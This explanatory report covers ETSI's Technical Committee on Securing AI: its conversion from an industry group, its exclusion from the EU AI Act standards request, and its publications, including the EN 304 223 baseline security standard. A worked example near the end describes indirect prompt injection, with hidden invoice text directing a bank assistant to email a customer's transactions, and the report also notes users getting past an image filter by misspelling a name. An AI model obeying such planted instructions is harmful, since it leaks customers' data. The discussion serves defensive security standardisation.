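# ETSI's Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI) and its part in EU AI Act standards

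## Why did ETSI turn its industry group on securing AI into a technical committee?

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a membership organisation that writes technical standards for telecommunications and other digital technology. In 2019 some of its members began working on the security of artificial intelligence in an Industry Specification Group (ISG), a temporary working group on a single area of technology. On 17 October 2023 ETSI announced that this group, ISG SAI (for "Securing Artificial Intelligence"), would become a technical committee, TC SAI.

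In its announcement, ETSI (2023) said it made the change because its internal rules, the ETSI Directives, bar industry groups from any work covered by a standardisation request. A standardisation request is a formal decision in which the European Commission asks named standards organisations to write standards in support of EU law or policy. Technical committees may do this work, so TC SAI would be able to contribute directly. ETSI mentioned three laws that might lead to such requests: the AI Act, which the EU institutions were still negotiating; the Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of products with digital components; and NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of organisations that provide important services.

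The Commission had sent out its request for AI Act standards nearly five months before the announcement, and it did not ask ETSI.

### Requests, harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

EU law recognises three European standardisation organisations: ETSI, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation). The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies and committees, and experts who want to work on their standards apply through one of these members. Companies, research institutes, public authorities and associations can join ETSI directly. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21.

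Regulation 1025/2012 (consolidated text, European Union, 2024) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". A European Standard is a standard that one of the three European standardisation organisations has adopted. A harmonised standard is a European Standard adopted on the basis of a Commission request, for the application of EU harmonisation legislation.

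A request lists the standards the Commission wants and their deadlines. The organisations that receive it can accept or refuse. If an organisation accepts, a technical committee drafts the standards, and the organisation adopts and publishes them. The Commission then checks each standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on the standard carries a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission's published answers on AI Act standards, this moves the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to show that the product does not conform.

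Under the AI Act, the presumption of conformity mainly benefits providers of high-risk AI systems, which are subject to the Act's main technical requirements. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, the quality of datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. A company can comply without using the standards, but it then has to show by other means that it meets the law. It therefore matters which organisation receives the Commission's request. ETSI can write a standard on AI cybersecurity on its own initiative, and companies can follow it, but without a request it is not a harmonised standard and gives them no presumption of conformity.

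### Industry groups and technical committees

An industry group is quick to set up. At least four ETSI members ask for one, and the Director-General, ETSI's chief executive, creates it for up to two years and can extend it for up to two years at a time. The rules in force when TC SAI first met are in version 48 of ETSI's *Directives*, dated 1 December 2023 (ETSI, 2023). Full and associate members can attend and vote. Observer members and organisations outside ETSI can attend and contribute, but not vote, once they have signed an agreement and paid any meeting fee. When a group's work moves to a technical committee, the Director-General must encourage and help the outside organisations to become ETSI members, which implies that their right to take part does not transfer automatically.

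An industry group tries to reach consensus, and its chair may call a vote if that fails. The founding members set much of the voting procedure when they write the group's terms of reference. They choose whether every member can vote or only those who have attended two of the last three plenary meetings, and whether each member has one vote or a number that rises with its class of contribution to ETSI's budget. They also choose whether a proposal needs a simple majority or 71% of the votes cast. If a proposal falls short, the chair counts again using only the votes of full members, the class for organisations established in Europe. A technical committee cannot design its own procedure and follows the decision-making rules that the Directives set for ETSI's technical bodies in general.

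The two kinds of group also differ in what they can publish. The rules below come from version 53 of the Directives, which ETSI (2026) issued on 1 September 2026.

| Document | Drafted by | Adopted by |
|---|---|---|
| Group Report, Group Specification | Industry group | The industry group itself |
| Technical Report (TR), Technical Specification (TS) | Technical committee | The technical committee itself |
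| ETSI Guide, ETSI Standard | Technical committee | ETSI's full and associate members, in a 60-day vote |
| European Standard (EN) on ETSI's own initiative | Technical committee | National standards organisations |
| European Standard (EN) in answer to a request | Technical committee | National standards bodies, in a weighted vote |

A European Standard has much more reach than anything an industry group can issue. By default, national bodies have three months to announce it and another six to publish or endorse it as a national standard, and they must withdraw national standards that conflict with it. But the committee that drafts a standard in answer to a request has less control over it. National bodies decide whether the work starts, and they vote on the result. If anyone submits a technical comment during the combined consultation and vote, ETSI disregards the vote, and the committee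 must deal with the comments before the national bodies decide again.

Under clause 3.1 of the Directives, an industry group (ISG) "shall not deal with activities mandated by EC/EFTA", meaning the European Commission or the European Free Trade Association. The wording is the same in the 2023 and 2026 versions. The clause also includes a weaker rule that an ISG *should* not deal with health, safety, the environment, the public interest or the basic interests of consumers. Both rules made an industry group a poor fit for the AI Act, which is a law about health, safety and fundamental rights.

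It is unclear from clause 3.1 whether "mandated" refers only to work that the Commission has asked ETSI to do or to any subject on which the Commission has issued a request, whichever organisation received it. ETSI's paraphrase in October 2023, about activities "covered by" a request, fits the wider reading better. On that reading, the AI Act request, which includes an item on cybersecurity, had already barred ISG SAI from part of its field, so the group had a reason to convert even if ETSI never received a request on AI. However, ETSI presented the change as a way to contribute to requests and did not make this argument.

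### From ISG SAI to TC SAI

ETSI launched ISG SAI in the autumn of 2019. Sharma reported in *ETSI Launches Industry Specification Group on Securing AI* that the founding members included the telecoms companies BT and Telefónica, the equipment maker Huawei, the consultancy Cadzow Communications and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They gave the group three tasks: protecting AI systems from attack, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI to improve security against other threats. These tasks reflected a worry that autonomous systems might act against the people who rely on them, by design or because of someone's malice, and that the usual cycle of finding risks and deploying countermeasures would need rethinking. The group first met in Sophia Antipolis on 23 October, and it appointed Alex Leadbeater of BT as chair at its second meeting.

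The group was considering the AI Act well before the conversion. In February 2023, ISG SAI elected Scott Cadzow of Cadzow Communications as its chair. According to ETSI (2023), he wanted to make the group a European centre of excellence on securing AI, and saw ETSI as well placed to address the standardisation challenges posed by the coming Act.

Under the Directives, an industry group's work passes to a technical committee after the ISG, the committee or both propose the transfer, the Director-General endorses it and the ETSI Board approves it. The Director-General then steers the transition and closes the ISG. If ETSI followed this procedure, the Board must have approved the transfer of SAI's work, but ETSI's public notices do not mention the Board or give a date for its approval. The notice of 7 December 2023, in which ETSI (2023) repeated the argument about standardisation requests, uses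 the phrase "it was decided" without identifying who decided.

ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* says that the group's members agreed to the move, and it adds a second reason. Interest in AI was growing, and the members recognised that standards would be necessary "for some time", which favoured a lasting body over a temporary one. The move may also have been somewhat urgent. If ETSI had granted ISG SAI the full two years both at the start and on its first extension, that extension would have run out on 23 October 2023, six days after the announcement. ETSI has not said that this played any part.

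TC SAI first met on 4 December 2023. Its members elected Cadzow as chair and adopted 11 work items, some of them inherited from the industry group, according to *ETSI's Committee on Securing AI Decides on New Work* (ETSI, 2023). Two months later, in *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*, Cadzow (2024) told an ETSI conference that the "S" in the committee's name stood for more than security, because AI also had to be safe, societal and suitable. A technical committee can cover that range of subjects more easily than an industry group can, given what the Directives advise industry groups to avoid. Cadzow also said the committee had "the opportunity to lead on the standards that fit to Europe" and would take it.

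### Why the AI Act request did not go to ETSI

ETSI had at first seemed likely to receive the request. In the spring of 2022 the Commission sent a first draft to the European standardisation organisations, ETSI, CEN and CENELEC. Lindsay Frost, who chaired the group that coordinates ETSI's work on AI, described the draft in *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Frost, 2022), published on ETSI's blog on 1 June. According to the post, all three organisations had indicated that the work fell within their competence, and ETSI was preparing to comment on the draft and divide the technical work among its committees.

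Six months later, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), dated 5 December, contains nearly the same sentence about competence but names only CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI. In the draft, the Commission asks these two for the standards on all ten subjects, originally by 31 January 2025, and the final article makes them the sole addressees. They must consult ETSI, chiefly on security, where the Commission acknowledged that ETSI had "specific expertise". The Commission adopted the final request on 22 May 2023. It was also addressed to CEN and CENELEC alone, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) confirms.

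The December draft gives no reason for the change, but the Commission had earlier criticised ETSI in general. In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, which Hennessy and Mügge quote at length in *European standardization in flux* (2026), it complained that decision-making in the European organisations, "in particular in ETSI", gave "uneven voting power to certain corporate interests". It wrote that some multinationals had acquired more votes than bodies that represent all the stakeholders. This is possible because companies can join ETSI directly and vote for themselves, while in CEN and CENELEC they have to work through national bodies. The Commission asked the organisations to reform and warned that it would consider revising Regulation 1025/2012 if they made too little progress.

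The press connected this dispute to the AI request. The French news site ActuIA reported that the Commission had criticised ETSI for letting non-European players influence it and for being slow to review its governance. ActuIA itself drew the causal link when it wrote that the request "was therefore addressed only to CEN and CENELEC". Hennessy and Mügge go further and write that the Commission "deliberately demoted" ETSI, but their source is a Euractiv news report of 7 December 2022, not a statement by the Commission.

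The inference is reasonable, but the documented criticism does not fully explain the timing. The Commission published its complaint about ETSI's voting in February 2022 and still included ETSI in the first draft that spring. Of the reasons ActuIA gives, only the slow pace of reform could explain the change between then and December, and it is the least documented. CEN and CENELEC already had JTC 21 and agreements that let them adopt international AI standards as European ones, which would be a more innocent explanation, but both were in place before the first draft and so do not explain the change.

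In the same month, the EU amended Regulation 1025/2012 so that only representatives of national standards bodies may take decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. The Commission said the amendment, Regulation 2022/2480 of 14 December 2022, was meant to prevent undue influence from actors outside the EU and the European Economic Area. The new rule applied from July 2023, according to *Origins of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI)*, a conference paper from Tilburg University, and ETSI rewrote its Directives to match. The national vote in the last row of the table above results from this change. By the time TC SAI first met, ETSI had changed the voting rules that the Commission objected to, at least for requested standards. The Commission had issued its AI Act request in May 2023, before the amendment applied.

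Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (2023), of the Brussels think tank ECIPE, disputed the Commission's diagnosis in an occasional paper. They argued that the strategy rested on a belief that the system favoured non-EU multinationals, and that by seeking more control over standards, the EU risked damaging a system that worked well. The German digital industry association Bitkom objected to the AI request. It welcomed the Commission's early start, while Parliament and Council were still finalising the Act, because standards might then be ready in time. But it was "highly concerned" that the Commission had excluded one of the three standards organisations that Regulation 1025/2012 recognises, and it expected "very negative consequences" for a large part of European industry and its adoption of AI. The objection did not change the list of addressees.

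ETSI could still hope for a later request when it announced the conversion. The Commission had written in the December 2022 draft that it might amend the request once the AI Act became law, though even then it spoke of asking CEN and CENELEC for the harmonised standards. The conversion made the group eligible to work on any future request about AI, as well as on requests under the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2, but only the Commission could make ETSI an addressee of the AI Act request.

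## What has the committee worked on and published?

ETSI's web page *TC SAI* lists four areas of work for the committee. The first three, protecting AI, countering attacks that use it, and using it for defence, were the industry group's original tasks. The fourth, added later, is the societal security and safety of AI, on which ETSI offers guidance and recommendations for responsible use. TC SAI also advises ETSI's other groups on securing AI and responds to EU policy requests on the subject.

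Sources differ on whether the societal area includes ethics. In his slides of February 2024, Cadzow left ethics out of the committee's remit. A requirement in an ETSI standard has to be unambiguous and testable, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could write an ethical requirement that was both. One of his examples was an AI system that runs a milking shed. People have long disagreed about whether it is wrong to take a calf from its mother, so the designers have no agreed rule to build in. A later ETSI leaflet nevertheless describes the societal area as ensuring "safe, ethical deployment". The committee has so far dealt with ethical questions mainly in informative reports, which do not need testable requirements.

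According to the same leaflet, Cadzow has three vice-chairs, George Sharkov, Alec Brusilovsky and Li Tieyan, and ETSI's Kim Nordström supports them as technical officer. The committee's participants are network operators, technology manufacturers, end users, governments and regulators. It works with TC CYBER, ETSI's cybersecurity committee, and with TC DATA on privacy and data protection.

### What it inherited

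By February 2024, Cadzow's list of the committee's work items had grown from 11 at the first meeting to 12, nine of them inherited from the industry group. The other three, all new, were a survey of organisations working on AI security worldwide, a report applying the Critical Security Controls (an existing list of security measures) to AI, and a comparison of the AI Act with ETSI's work. Cadzow also planned to turn several more of the industry group's reports and unfinished drafts into committee documents.

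The table matches the industry group's documents with their successors, using that list and the publications in Cadzow's *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (2025). It matches the deepfake report by subject. Land Mobile covered that report in *ETSI publishes deepfake study* when the industry group released it.

| Industry group document | TC SAI successor | Version dated |
|---|---|---|
| GR SAI 001, threat ontology | TS 104 050 | March 2025 |
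| GR SAI 002, data supply chain security | TR 104 048 | January 2025 |
| GR SAI 003 (draft), security testing | TR 104 066 | July 2024 |
| GR SAI 004, problem statement | TR 104 221 | January 2025 |
| GR SAI 005, mitigation strategies | TR 104 222 | July 2024 |
| GR SAI 007, explicability and transparency | TS 104 224 | by May 2025 |
| GR SAI 008 (draft), privacy | TR 104 225 | April 2024 |
| GR SAI 009, computing platforms | TS 104 033 | May 2026 |
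| GR SAI 011, deepfakes | TR 104 062 | July 2024 |

Only three of the nine became Technical Specifications, the type of document that can contain requirements. The other six are still informative.

### The threat ontology

The industry group wrote an ontology, a model of the concepts in a field and the relations between them, to define what an AI threat is and how it differs from other threats. The group started from a taxonomy in ETSI's existing method of risk analysis, where every relation has the form "is a" (forgery is a manipulation, and manipulation is a threat). A taxonomy like this cannot easily show an attack that has several steps. For example, an attacker often has to intercept data before impersonating an authorised user, and may then use the false identity to corrupt other data. An ontology can record these dependencies, as well as relations that differ in each direction, such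 as trust between a pupil and a teacher. In the group's ontology, a threat consists of an asset, an agent and a harmful action by the agent on the asset.

ETSI published the first version as a Group Report in January 2022 (ETSI, 2022) and the revision as TS 104 050 (ETSI, 2025). The committee kept the scope almost word for word and added definitions of narrow, general and superintelligent AI. Applying the specification now requires two outside documents, the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 and ETSI's risk-analysis method. The 2022 report required none. The committee also cut an alternative mathematical approach, the chapter on AI and risk assessment, and a section on ontologies for devices. The revision took 15 months, according to the dates in AI Standards Hub's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*.

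ETSI's drafting rules do not allow the word "shall" in a Group Report, so the ontology can contain requirements now that its status has changed. But it is still mainly a vocabulary and a model, which other documents can cite but which contains little for a company to comply with. Both versions concentrate on "weak AI", meaning software for specific, pre-defined reasoning tasks, because the writers thought that anything close to independent sentience was probably decades away. That definition does not fit well with the general-purpose language models that the committee covers in its report on generative AI.

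### Problem statement, explicability, telecoms and proofs of concept

The problem statement, TR 104 221, identifies which security properties (confidentiality, integrity and availability) are at risk at each stage of a machine-learning system's life. According to Cadzow's summary, integrity is the concern while developers collect and prepare data, and all three properties are at risk during training and deployment. The report also describes real attacks and discusses bias, ethics and explainability.

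TS 104 224 is about designing AI platforms so that their data, algorithms and frameworks can support a claim that decisions are explainable and transparent. TR 104 051 examines the security and privacy problems of using AI in the telecoms industry. TR 104 067, from April 2024, provides a framework for proofs of concept, which are trial implementations meant to show that a technique works.

### Security requirements for computing platforms

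In December 2023, ETSI expected a specification on AI computing platforms to be the committee's first and to appear within a few months. ETSI published it in May 2026 as TS 104 033, after at least five other specifications (ETSI, 2026). It applies to the hardware and basic software that run AI models in data centres and at the edge of networks, including accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computing.

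The committee adopted the industry group's threat analysis unchanged and added requirements for designers. Designers must disable external physical interfaces, such as debugging ports, after manufacture and prohibit remote access with full administrator rights. The platform must have a secure boot mechanism, which checks the system's software for tampering when the system starts. Customers who share a platform must not have access to each other's data or reserved chip capacity. A platform that trains models must be able to restore a training run interrupted by a fault or an attack.

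Several protections specific to AI are only recommendations. A platform should check that nobody has altered a model before running it, detect attempts to steal a model or extract sensitive data through its answers, and offer a model bill of materials, which is a protected record of how developers trained the model. Oddly for a security specification, the document requires platforms to support TS 104 224 on explicability but only recommends that they support EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline standard for AI security.

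When ETSI (2026) announced the document in June, Cadzow called its requirements "concrete and actionable". The ban on remote administrator access certainly fits that description. But the document also recommends making it "difficult" for a customer to infer that another customer exists. Without a measure of difficulty, this recommendation would fail the test of clarity that Cadzow had applied to ethics.

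### A shared format for AI incidents

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, including the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) and the AI Incident Database. Their records are hard to combine because they are structured differently, and there is no common way to find out which collections exist. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) similarly reports that existing databases lack the detail and standard structure needed for consistent analysis. To address these problems, TC SAI developed the AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE), which ETSI published in two parts in March 2026.

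ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets out a format for directories of resources such as databases and specifications. Each entry gives one resource's name, its address and a contact. Anyone can host a directory, and no central office runs the system. A directory can list other directories, which lets hosts find, copy and synchronise them. The committee took the design from GCVE, a decentralised system that catalogues software vulnerabilities and is supported by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

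The incident record itself is in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026). It has 30 fields. One gives the version of the format, and the others follow the 29 criteria of the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. Besides the version, the person reporting an incident must provide:

- a title and a description;
- the AI system's relation to the incident, for example as direct cause or contributing factor;
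- information about themselves;
- a link to supporting material;
- the severity and the type of harm.

Optional fields cover the people affected, the industry, any link to the training data, the system's degree of autonomy and the steps needed to reproduce the incident. The date, the country, the AI system's name and its developer are also optional. The OECD made these details optional too, which helps people report incidents when they know only some of the details. But records without them cannot show which systems fail most often.

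Anyone who knows of an incident can submit a record, including regulators, campaign groups, developers, users and affected people. The committee did not specify who sends records to whom. It had three groups of users in mind: independent collectors of incident reports, governments with their own repositories, and companies dealing with vulnerabilities in their AI products.

The AI Act's rules on reporting incidents are the clearest example of how organisations might share an AICIE record. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident is a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a company using the system discovers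 the incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The authority notifies the Commission. With AICIE, the company could start a record, the provider could complete it, and every recipient could load the same file. The authorities would first have to agree to accept the format, since the Act does not mention it.

The published version is not ready for this. The annex that defines the machine-readable record still has "tbd" where web addresses belong, and it lacks commas and quotation marks, so standard software cannot read it as printed. The severity list contains "incident" twice and omits "disaster", the OECD's highest level, even though the first part of AICIE defines an AI disaster. The task list omits "content generation", which is what generative AI mainly does. These look like copying errors. The text allows free-form answers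 for both severity and task, but the machine-readable version does not.

The design also has gaps. The first part defines a unique identifier for each incident, but the record has no field for it, so two databases could not use it to recognise reports of the same event. In slides from May 2025, Cadzow promised a scoring system for incidents, but neither part contains one.

ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, are drafting a standard that competes with AICIE, ISO/IEC 25870. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents* describes its scope as the data elements of incident reports. Slides from the US standards agency NIST show that this draft also adapts the OECD framework. Converting records between the two formats should be easy if both stay close to the OECD's criteria, but AICIE already differs from them on severity and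 tasks.

### The report on generative AI

In January 2026 ETSI published TR 104 159, a purely informative report on generative AI. It covers harms including copyright infringement, misinformation, leaks of confidential data, malicious code, phishing and deepfakes. Its central argument is that people could already cause all of these harms without generative AI, but generative AI has made them much faster and easier to produce on a large scale.

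The report is most useful on the limits of countermeasures. Developers can filter users' requests, but filters struggle to tell satire from abuse, and users misspelled Taylor Swift's name to get around one that blocked images of public figures. Anyone who modifies an open-source model can remove its filters. Labels that record where an image came from can help viewers identify fakes, but makers of harmful tools will not add them, and if labels become normal, people may doubt genuine images without them. Even a reliable label does little to help the victim of a sexual deepfake, because the harm does not depend on viewers believing the image is real.

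The section on malicious code is out of date. It is based on the premise that generative AI cannot independently create working malware, and its only advice is to review anti-malware tools and train employees.

### Publications and work in progress

Cadzow counted 16 publications and six active work items in May 2025. A year later, *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC*, a catalogue from the document reseller iTeh Standards, listed 17 publications but omitted the generative AI report, the two parts of AICIE and the computing platform specification. Those four bring the total to at least 21 by the end of May 2026. Fourteen are Technical Reports, which are informative only. Six are Technical Specifications: the five discussed above and TS 104 223, on baseline security. The remaining one is a European Standard, EN 304 223, which grew out of TS 104 223. These totals appear to leave out TR 104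 029, a survey of AI security organisations that the committee updates at every meeting.

There is little public evidence that organisations use these documents. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists the original threat ontology, *ETSI GR SAI 001 V 1.1.1*, but nobody has submitted a use case for it. That is weak evidence that the ontology is unused, since users have no particular reason to report to the catalogue. The clearest use is within the committee, which makes TS 104 224 a requirement for computing platforms.

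Three of the six items active in May 2025 have since led to publications, and the survey continues. The other two were still proposals then. One would turn the privacy report into a specification with requirements, such as ensuring that data removed from an AI system cannot be recovered. The other is a report on functional safety, or how developers can keep an AI product working safely once it is in use. The committee has also announced a third part of AICIE, for security incidents. In January 2026, Wired-Gov reported that TS 104 216, on assessing conformity with the baseline security requirements, was in development.

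## How did EN 304 223 become a European Standard, and what does it require?

EN 304 223 began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary set of security measures for organisations that build or use AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued the code in January 2025. ETSI published nearly the same text as a Technical Specification that April and as a European Standard in December.

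### From a British code to an ETSI specification

DSIT developed the code with the NCSC, which had helped to found ISG SAI in 2019. They built on guidelines that the NCSC had published in November 2023 and that 19 international partners had endorsed. DSIT then asked for views between May and August 2024. The government's plan was endorsed by 80% of respondents, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Many respondents wanted more guidance on how to apply the code, so DSIT commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos.

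On the day it published the code, the UK government (2025) announced in a press notice that it would submit the text to ETSI's Securing AI committee, which would use it to develop a global standard. The code's web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (UK government, 2025), already listed the numbers of the two future ETSI documents, TS 104 223 for the code and TR 104 128 for the guide.

TC SAI completed TS 104 223 on 15 April 2025, less than eleven weeks after the British publication, according to the catalogue entry for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The work was quick because a Technical Specification needs only the committee's own approval, and the members kept the code's 13 principles and almost all of its wording. They changed "UK consumers" to "consumers", counted organisations that maintain an AI system among its operators, and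 added notes connecting the code's roles to those in the AI Act.

### The European vote

The committee then proposed the text as a European Standard, which an industry group could not have done. The committee acted on its own initiative, not at the Commission's request, so the draft went through ETSI's ordinary EN Approval Procedure.

ETSI's *Standards making process* describes how a draft becomes a European Standard. Once the committee has approved a draft, ETSI sends it to the national standards organisations, which consult interested parties in their countries and then vote. Each country has one weighted vote, and the draft passes with at least 71% of the weighted votes cast. If it passes and nobody has sent technical comments, ETSI publishes it. Otherwise the committee has to consider the comments and revise the draft where necessary, and the national organisations vote again. The first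 round lasts 90 days and the second, according to ETSI, another 60. European organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests can comment but not vote.

The first round for EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI gives 8 December as the adoption date. That left no time for a second vote, so if ETSI followed its procedure, the national organisations sent no comments that it classed as technical.

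*A world first* (2026), an article in ETSI's magazine, calls the procedure "rigorous" and describes how ETSI gathered feedback through national bodies in more than 30 European countries. Those bodies could have stopped the standard, but they do not seem to have changed its substance. The main consultation that shaped the text was the British one in 2024.

Adoption gave national organisations the usual deadlines of 31 March 2026 to announce the standard and 30 September to adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025 and Slovenia completed its adoption on 7 January 2026, both before ETSI (2026) announced the standard on 14 January. Under ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023), national organisations also accept a "standstill", which means they may not publish a new or revised standard that is not in line with the European one unless ETSI's General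 Assembly lifts the standstill. Companies have no such duties because the standard is voluntary.

### What changed between the specification and the standard

The provisions have the same wording in the specification and the European Standard, and the main change is in the references. ETSI had listed 21 outside documents as "necessary for the application" of the specification. They included an international standard on information security, but also Google's AI security framework, an Amazon white paper on adopting AI, a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a software toolkit from Nvidia. In the European Standard, ETSI (2025) made all 21 informative, so a company can conform without reading any of them. The committee had already made this change in the draft it sent out for the vote.

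The other changes are small. The committee renamed the "Audience" clause "Stakeholders", moved the lifecycle description into the introduction, and added a reference to TS 104 216, a planned specification for assessing whether AI systems meet the standard.

Several mistakes survived into the standard. Its definition of end-users still mentions expectations that "the voluntary Code" has placed on developers, although the standard is no longer that code. It defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems", nearly the opposite of what the name suggests. The British code contains the same phrase. The committee also added two cross-references in the specification and seems to have swapped them. One directs readers to the supply-chain clause for details on securing data, and the other directs them to the infrastructure clause for provisions on open source.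 These errors do little practical harm, but a close technical review would probably have caught them.

### Phases, principles and provisions

The standard covers the life of an AI system in five phases, from design to disposal. Each phase has one or more principles, and each principle has between two and nine provisions. A provision with "shall" contains a requirement, and one with only "should" is a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a requirement.

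| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Risk management; 4. Human responsibility | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring | 8 | 3 | 5 |
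| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Maintenance is the only phase with more recommendations than requirements. It is also when a system is in use and exposed to attackers.

The standard defines five stakeholder groups. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. System operators deploy it in their infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data it uses. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and affected entities are others it may affect. An organisation can belong to several groups at once. Nearly all the duties fall on developers, operators and custodians. Provision 5.2.1-4 also requires end-users to protect sensitive data, though a company can do little to guarantee that its customers will do so.

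### Example: a bank's customer assistant

Suppose a bank builds an assistant for its customers on a language model that it rents from another company. A customer uploads an invoice and asks for a summary. The invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the customer's transaction history to an outside address. The model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the invoice as one sequence of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. ETSI mentions the attack in the standard's introduction but not in any of its 72 provisions, so the protection has to come from provisions that are more general.

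The model company is a developer. The bank is a developer because it created the assistant, and a system operator because it deploys it. The bank is also a data custodian for its customers' data. The main duties divide as follows.

| Provision | Model company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-4, external components | Assesses any components it takes from others | Assesses the security risks of the rented model |
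| 5.1.2-6, permissions | Limits the access of any tools it connects to the model | Limits the assistant's access to accounts, email and payments |
| 5.1.3-2, unresolved threats | Tells the bank about threats it cannot resolve | Passes the information on to users |
| 5.2.3-3, repeated evaluations | Re-evaluates any released model it builds on | Re-runs evaluations of the rented model |
| 5.2.5-1, testing before release | Tests the model as part of a security assessment | Does the same for the assistant, as its developer |
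| 5.2.5-2, testing before deployment | Supports the bank's tests | Tests the assistant |
| 5.4.2-1, logging | Logs activity if it also counts as an operator | Logs system and user actions |

Provision 5.1.2-6 is the most effective of these against the hidden instruction. Under it, the bank may give the assistant only the permissions it needs to do its job, and must assess their risks. An assistant that summarises invoices does not need to send email to outside addresses. If it cannot send such email, the attack fails even when the model follows the instruction.

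The provision helps less if the bank wants the assistant to make payments, because the assistant then needs permission to pay, and a hidden instruction could cause it to misuse that permission. Having a person approve each payment would be a safeguard, but 5.1.4-1 only recommends that the system allow human oversight. If the bank relies on human oversight to control a risk, 5.1.4-3 requires it to build, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. A bank that does not use human oversight avoids this duty but must still manage the risk another way.

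The bank also has to test the assistant, but it chooses the tests. No provision requires the bank to plant hidden instructions in sample documents, or sets how many such attacks may succeed. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires "checks and sanitisation" of data and inputs, which might catch the white text. But the provision applies "when designing the model", and it is unclear whether that covers a document uploaded months after launch.

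If the attack succeeds, the logs should record what the assistant did. The bank must keep them, but 5.4.2-2 only recommends analysing them for anomalies and security breaches. The bank could therefore conform to the standard and still not discover the leak until a customer complains. 5.2.2-5 does at least require it to have a plan for such an incident.

### How demanding is the standard?

None of the 72 provisions sets a numerical threshold, such as a maximum success rate for attacks, a deadline for security updates or a minimum period for keeping logs. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that a system is designed "to withstand adversarial AI attacks", but a company whose model resists 99 attacks in 100 cannot tell from the text whether it conforms. Cadzow had argued that ETSI requirements must be unambiguous and testable, but this provision does not meet either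 condition.

Other provisions more openly leave the choice to the organisation. Operators choose controls partly by cost and "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", so two banks facing the same threat could use different protections and both conform to the standard. Developers must provide security updates "where possible" and give confidential model weights "proportionate" protection.

Some flexibility is reasonable in a baseline meant for both a small shop's chatbot and a large developer's newest model. Fixed numbers would also go out of date, because attacks on AI systems change quickly. And some requirements are easy to check, such as whether a developer has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and whether it releases cryptographic hashes, which let others verify that nobody has altered a model's components.

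The standard is weaker on oversight, testing and monitoring. Four of its five provisions on human responsibility and three of its four on monitoring are only recommendations. It also recommends, but does not require, using independent security testers and repeating security tests after a major update. It does require evaluations to be re-run on released models, which partly makes up for not requiring new security tests after updates, but it does not specify when or how often.

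The exemption for research is narrow. ETSI did not design the standard for academics who create and test systems "only for research purposes" and will not deploy them. The standard does not mention companies' research laboratories, so an unreleased commercial model appears to be within scope. This matters because such a model can be worth stealing well before its release.

### The implementation guide and the missing assessment method

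Much of the practical detail is in ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, May 2025), which has 74 pages compared with the standard's 16. For each provision, it describes the threat and suggests measures for four kinds of project: a chatbot built on an outside company's model, a fraud detection system, a commercial language model and an open-access language model. The committee wrote the guide for TS 104 223, but it also works for the European Standard because the provisions and numbering are the same.

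The bank's assistant closely matches the first case. To limit permissions, the guide recommends listing every system the chatbot can reach and asking a security specialist what harm it could do with that access. The bank should consider what would happen if the assistant used its connections in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose, because an attacker can force an AI system to act. For chatbots that retrieve documents, the guide recommends recording which ones they retrieved, which could help investigators find the source of a hidden instruction. It also mentions prompt injection by name and suggests validating inputs to prevent it.

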